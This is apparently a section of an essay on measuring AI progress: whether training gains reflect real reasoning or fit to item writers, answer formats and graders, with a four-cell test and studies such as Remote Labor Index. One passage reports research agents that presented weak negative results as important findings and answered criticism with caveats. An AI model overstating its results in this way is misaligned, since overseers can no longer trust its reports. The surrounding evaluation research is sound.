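Large human examinations supply answers from thousands of people, but many benchmarks have results from fewer than 100 models, and some analyses use far fewer. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, estimated four properties for each of 41,871 items from the right-or-wrong results of only 12 models, although their neural network also combined information across items. The estimates stayed fairly stable when the researchers used random subsets of the items, but they used the same 12 models each time, so this doesn't show that other models would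 give similar estimates.

Item response theory also assumes that models' answers are independent given their abilities and the properties of the items. This is unlikely to hold for models trained on much the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong option, especially if they come from the same developer or are both highly accurate.

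In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. An audit that relies on agreement among strong models would have the same weakness, because the models can agree on a wrong answer.

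Land and Bikel tried to reduce this problem by excluding models with very similar answers, but they acknowledge that their 114 models still amount to fewer independent ones. If the unexplained parts of any two models' answers had a correlation of just 0.05, the earlier formula for the effective number of items, applied here to models, would give about 17. Hardy and colleagues note that many entries on the public leaderboard are modified copies of a few base models. Luo and colleagues' 1,348 models come from the same leaderboard, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

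Similar training could also hide a shared clue completely. If developers trained every model on questions with two synonymous options until all the models exploited this clue equally well, it would raise every score by the same amount. It would then no longer add to the differences between models, so alpha in the pharmacology test would return to 0.71, its value without clues. All the scores would still be too high.

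## How to tell a gain in reasoning from a gain in fit

Response data can't reveal a pattern that all the questions in a set share, so a developer also needs results on questions from outside the set. Suppose a model's score on expert-written law questions rises by 20 points after training on similar questions. The developer needs to know how much of that rise would remain if other people had written the test questions in a different form.

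### One ability, several methods

Psychologists faced the same problem in tests of personality and intelligence. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) treated every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines the trait the tester wants to measure with a method, such as a multiple-choice format, that could also be used to measure other traits. Both affect scores, and the tester can separate their effects only by measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and correlating all the results.

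These invented figures apply the idea to language models:

| Pair of tests | What they share | Correlation across models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiple-choice pharmacology and written pharmacology | Subject | 0.60 |
| Multiple-choice pharmacology and multiple-choice contract law | Format | 0.75 |
| Multiple-choice pharmacology and written contract law | Neither | 0.40 |

Campbell and Fiske used four criteria. Tests of one trait by different methods should correlate substantially. They should correlate more than tests that share neither trait nor method, and more than tests of different traits that share a method. The traits should also relate to one another in the same pattern across methods. Here, the two pharmacology tests correlate at 0.60, which is higher than the 0.40 for tests that share neither subject nor format, but lower than the 0.75 for tests of different subjects in the same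 format. Sharing a format therefore raises the correlation between two scores more than sharing a subject does.

In a 1934 study of schoolchildren that Campbell and Fiske re-examined, classmates' ratings of a child's courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of the child's honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings seem to have measured mostly what classmates thought of the child in general.

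Campbell and Fiske also suggested treating each rater as a separate method, and evaluators can treat item writers the same way. They noted that independence is a matter of degree. For example, two writers who follow the same company's guidelines are less independent than two who have never seen those guidelines.

### The four-cell test

Correlations describe differences between models, but the same logic works for a developer who wants to explain a change in one model after training it. Before and after training, the developer tests the model on four sets of items that cover the same subject matter and were not used in training.

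| Gain after training | Same format as in training | New format |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same writers as in training | 20 points | 15 points |
| New writers | 14 points | 9 points |

Changing the writers lowers the gain by 6 points in either format, and changing the format lowers it by 5 points with either group of writers. When both change, 9 of the original 20 points remain.

The last cell also shows whether the two effects add up. If they do, the gain there can be calculated from the other three cells as 14 + 15 − 20 = 9 points. Suppose the model gained 12 instead. Changing the writers would then lower the gain by 6 points in the old format but only 3 in the new one. This could happen if some of the writers' habits exist only in one format. For example, a writer who likes to include two synonymous options can't do so in an essay question.

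A parallel test such as GSM1k uses new writers but keeps the same format, so it covers only one of the three new combinations of writers and format. Nobody seems to have published results for all four combinations, including the original, for a model trained on questions written by specialists.

### What the test assumes

The four sets have to be equally difficult, even though the developer compares each set only with itself. Under the two-parameter formula from item response theory, with a discrimination of 1.5, a model whose ability rises from 0 to 1 in training goes from 32% to 68% accuracy on items with a difficulty of 0.5, but only from 1% to 5% on items with a difficulty of 3. If the new writers happened to write the harder items, nearly all of the gain would seem to depend on the old writers. Before the experiment, the developer can give all four sets to several models that have not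 trained on either group's items, and adjust the sets until those models score about the same on each.

Both groups of writers also need to work from the same learning objectives. Otherwise, knowledge of the first group's favourite topics could be mistaken for familiarity with its wording. If both groups follow the same house rules, any gain from learning those rules will be counted in the 9 points that seem to carry over.

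The test needs many items. With 400 items per cell and scores near 50%, each score has a typical random error of 2.5 points, and each gain has one of about 3.5 points (somewhat less if the model answers the same items before and after). The estimated drop in gain from changing writers, averaged over the two formats, also has an error of about 3.5 points, so a drop of 6 points could easily be chance. With 1,600 items per cell, that error falls to about 1.8 points. The error will be larger if only a few people wrote the items, because items by the same person are not independent.

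### How benchmark builders argue for validity

Bean and colleagues show roughly how far common practice is from such a test. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading AI conferences, filtered them using keywords and a language model, and had 29 expert reviewers examine the remaining 445 benchmarks.

| What the benchmark's builders did | Share of benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
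| Presented evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with other benchmarks of something similar | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some items at random from a defined range of tasks | 17.1% |
| Used only items that were easy to obtain | 12.3% |

Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks in the review used complete real-world tasks. The review's figures are approximate, since two reviewers who examined the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale similar to kappa). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

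Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark builders should define the phenomenon they want to measure, including what the definition excludes, and control for unrelated skills that could affect the score. They should choose items that represent the whole range of tasks and report the limitations of any data they reuse. They should also check for contamination, report statistical uncertainty, study whether models' errors come from the phenomenon or from something else, and explain why the score supports their claim. Using these recommendations, the researchers judge GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity from anyone who uses it to make claims about logical reasoning.

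The detailed checklist covers half of the four-cell test. It includes measuring how format requirements affect scores, checking that the program reads answers accurately, and describing the people who rate answers, but it doesn't include recording who wrote the items. A benchmark could therefore meet every recommendation and still not let anyone compare old writers with new ones.

### Gains that don't depend on an item writer's taste

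Some recent results would be hard to explain as fit to the people who write the questions. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it so that a computer program can check every step. The program tests only whether each step is valid, so sounding like a mathematician would not get an invalid step accepted. The result is evidence of long, exact reasoning but not of discovering an argument, because mathematicians have had a proof since the 1990s.

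People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If a typing error in Fermat's Last Theorem required the exponent to be both greater than 2 and less than 2, no number would qualify, and a one-line proof would pass. That theorem is short enough to check by eye, but one that depends on hundreds of new definitions isn't. People also decide which theorems are worth proving.

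*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development, video and data analysis, and most are jobs that professionals had already done for clients. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and people compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

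In October 2025, the best agent reached 2.5%. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, and the other models reported in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* scored between 17.9% and 21.3%. The rise from about six projects to nearly a hundred is far too large to be due to chance. Models probably didn't gain much of it by learning the habits of question writers, because the briefs come from paid work and 230 of the projects are private. Developers can still buy similar projects for training, but that would matter little to a client who needs such work done.

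Three human evaluators vote on whether a reasonable client would accept the work. In 2025 they spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each evaluation, which is probably long enough to notice a bad logo but may be too short to find an error in a financial model. Mazeika and colleagues first tried separate rubrics for each project, but found that work could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards.

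The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time. When nearly all the work is bad, evaluators can agree without judging carefully. At an acceptance rate of 41.3%, random agreement would be only about 52%, so measuring agreement again at that rate would tell us much more about the evaluators. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as the agents' work became more complex.

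The rise may also have causes other than better reasoning. In 2025, 17.6% of the agents' submissions had corrupted files or similar faults, and 35.7% were incomplete. An agent that only learned to deliver complete files that open would score higher on the index. Clients would value that, but most people wouldn't call it reasoning.

Agents have also succeeded outside benchmarks. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store. A person had to step in once, when the agent could not find some login details it had stored.

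### Gains that depend on the format

Reinforcement learning on mathematics often seems to raise a model's scores on multiple-choice tests in other subjects. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) examines how much of this increase comes from how models present their answers. In training, a model learns to put its final answer in a box, a piece of mathematical typesetting. Many scoring programs check the box first, or check only the box.

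One test question asks for the average speed of a runner. Before training, the model wrote that the correct answer was B, 5 metres per second. After training, it put B in a box. Both answers were right, but a program that reads only boxed answers marked only the second one correct. On 500 school science questions, the model's score rose by 30.6 points when graded with this program. The gain was 9.8 points when the same responses were graded with Lyu's own program, which reads answers in either form.

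Across four pairs of models with seven billion weights each, the average reported gain shrank from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of it. The figure was 77% when language models read the responses independently, and 79% when the question itself asked for a boxed answer. But for a larger pair, with 32 billion weights and different training, almost none of the gain came from format. The results also depend on Lyu's choice of prompts and scoring programs, so the 82% figure may not apply to gains reported in other papers.

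In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for mathematics itself. Training a small Qwen model on competition problems raised its accuracy on MATH500, a set of such problems, from 71.6% to 79.8%. The share of answers with faulty reasoning fell from 26.6% to 19.6%, while the share with sound reasoning in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.6%. Better reasoning therefore accounts for about 7 of the 8.2 points gained.

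The two studies are compatible. Lyu found that on mathematics problems with written answers, models put almost every answer in a box even before training, so they had little to gain from learning to do so. A format gain is likely when a test requires a format that the untrained model rarely uses. Developers can easily check for one by rescoring the stored answers with a second program.

Changing how a problem is posed is a harder test than changing how a program reads the answer. In *SATQuest* (2025), a model trained on logic problems in mathematical notation barely improved on logically equivalent problems written as stories or machine-readable code. *Does Learning Mathematical Problem-Solving Generalize to Broader Reasoning?* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on mathematics solutions did slightly worse on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K and declined on nearly all the general reasoning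 tests.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026), by contrast, provides evidence that what models learn in one question format can carry over to another. The researchers rewrote hard open-ended problems in easier formats, trained models on correct solutions to these versions, and tested them on the originals. Models trained on four-option multiple-choice versions solved 11.1% of the original problems, compared with 15.5% for ten-option versions and 18.9% for fill-in-the-blank versions, so learning carried over better when the training format offered less help. But the problems were the same apart from their format, so remembered answers may explain part of the result.

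### Gains that depend on the subject or the judge

A gain can also be limited to the subjects a model trained on. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 16 benchmarks to compare 18 models before and after reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose by an average of 2.87 points in the subjects each model had trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others. One model, which gained 30.12 points in its own subject and lost 23.31 elsewhere, strongly affects both averages. If the averages count all models equally, the other 17 gained an average of about 1.3 points in their own subjects and lost about 2.0 elsewhere.

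To isolate the effect of the subject, the researchers also trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion weights, one each on mathematics, programming, and questions from other fields. Gains in mathematics carried over to programming and vice versa, but not to legal, financial or medical questions. Yin and colleagues also found that training on mathematics raised accuracy on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, from 58.5% to 82.9%. Training on ordinary chat requests raised it almost as much, to 82.3%, so part of the improvement may come from learning to give a clear, complete answer.

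Recent evidence is thinner on how models perform with writers not seen in training. The clearest drops in performance are still those that Geva and colleagues found with crowd workers in 2019. For grading criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges without the rubric often preferred the answers the model gave before training. Neither result shows how much of a current model's gain would remain with a different group of specialists.

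Even agreement with many independent experts may not lead to better results in practice. For *Knowledge without Wisdom*, 16 language models rated seven aspects of teaching from transcripts of primary-school mathematics lessons. Trained experts had already rated videos of the same lessons. The researchers also had estimates of how much more each teacher's pupils learned over the year than their earlier results predicted.

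The models agreed with one another more than with the experts. Those that agreed more with the experts were no better at picking out the teachers whose pupils learned more, and many were worse. Combining several models' ratings made this worse. The learning estimates are noisy, and the models were given only part of a transcript. The study compares existing models and doesn't measure the effect of training. Still, a developer who rewarded a model for agreeing with these experts could teach it to describe good teaching well without being able to recognise it.

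Something similar happened with research ideas. According to the survey *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), experts judged ideas from a language model more novel than those of human researchers. When experts carried out both sets of ideas, the advantage disappeared, and reviewers preferred the finished human projects. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better, but the result shows that experts' first impression of an idea can differ from experts' judgment of the finished project.

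### Whether verifiable and open-ended work are diverging

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable success and its performance on open-ended ones. Their main evidence is a pair of experiments in AI research. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and computing time for experiments. The original researchers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

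The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as important findings. They gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours and left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems while the work was under way, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A second system, built on GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in similar ways on one of the questions.

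This is good evidence that those agents could not do the research well, but it does not yet show that the gap is growing, because it covers only two papers at one point in time. Newer models have since come out. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and after months of work on the same question they may have preferred their own approach, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. Such a preference would count as a writer's habit in the four-cell test, but it is unlikely to explain scores this low.

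Yin and colleagues ran experiments that suggest how a gap could arise. They measured conversational ability by how often a model's answers win on AlpacaEval, where another language model picks the better of two answers.

| Training | MATH500 | AlpacaEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics, with a program checking answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Chat, with a reward model scoring answers | 79.2% | 61.2% |

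Training on checkable answers improved conversation a good deal, but far less than training on conversation did. A different model trained on 46 times as many questions with checkable answers reached only 30.3%. Some of the remaining difference could come from biases in the models that judge the answers. But the chat-trained model also led by 77.0% to 62.8% on a second test that discounts length and formatting. So if developers train mostly on what they can check, models may improve at both checkable tasks and conversation while the gap between the two grows.

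The Remote Labor Index is the main evidence against a general divergence. No program can check a logo or a floor plan, yet the best score rose by almost 39 points in 13 months. However, freelance clients describe what they want in a brief, whereas a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. Progress may therefore depend more on whether a task has a clear goal than on whether its answer can be checked. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models, which would show whether performance on tasks without a clear goal is improving.

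### Which habits belong to the work

Experts could reasonably object to discounting every part of a gain that depends on who wrote the items, as this section has done so far, because their habits are part of their expertise. A physician who always asks about a patient's other medicines before recommending a new one is following a convention, and reasons better because of it. A lawyer who cites cases in the standard form makes the argument easy for a judge to check. A developer who trained a model to ignore all such habits would lose part of what the experts were paid to teach.

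Campbell and Fiske, like Messick, accepted that whether an influence is unwanted depends on what the tester wants to measure. The four-cell test can't show whether the writers' influence is unwanted. Suppose English lawyers wrote the training items and American lawyers wrote the new ones. The 6 points that depend on the writers could then reflect English legal practice, which a London law firm would want the model to know, or a preference for long introductions.

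The objection doesn't justify every habit, though, because the writers at one company can share customs that the rest of their profession doesn't. To tell company customs from professional ones, a developer can first look at work that other experts did for real clients before any AI company paid them. If a habit is rare in ordinary legal memos or hospital letters, it is probably the company's house style.

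A common habit can still be useless, because professions keep some pointless customs. The developer next tests the habit by removing it from half of a set of answers, without changing their substance, and giving all the answers to people who have to act on them. If pharmacists make more mistakes with the answers that lack it, or a clerk takes longer to check a citation, the habit is worth keeping. A binding rule is worth keeping even if it is arbitrary, because a court can reject a document that breaks it.

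| Habit | Likely effect of removing it | Does it belong? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Giving units with a drug dose | More dosing errors | Yes |
| Starting a solution with "Recall that" | None | No |
| Putting the final answer in a box | Some programs miss it, but people don't | Only if such a program will read it |
| Telling every patient to see a doctor | Harm in urgent cases, less clutter in trivial ones | Only in some cases |

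Such experiments can miss habits that prevent rare disasters. If a habit prevents one serious error in 10,000 cases, a trial with 500 answers in each group has only about a 5% chance of showing even one such error. The developer then has to rely on accident records and experts' reasons for the habit. Experts' approval alone is weaker evidence, as the classroom study shows, but a reason is better evidence than a preference if other people can check it.

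Once the developer has decided which habits belong, it can grade the same answers again without the criteria that reward those habits. Suppose the habits are rules of English courts, and the drop caused by changing writers shrinks from 6 points to 2 after regrading. The London firm can then count 13 points of the gain as real, while an American firm should still count only 9.
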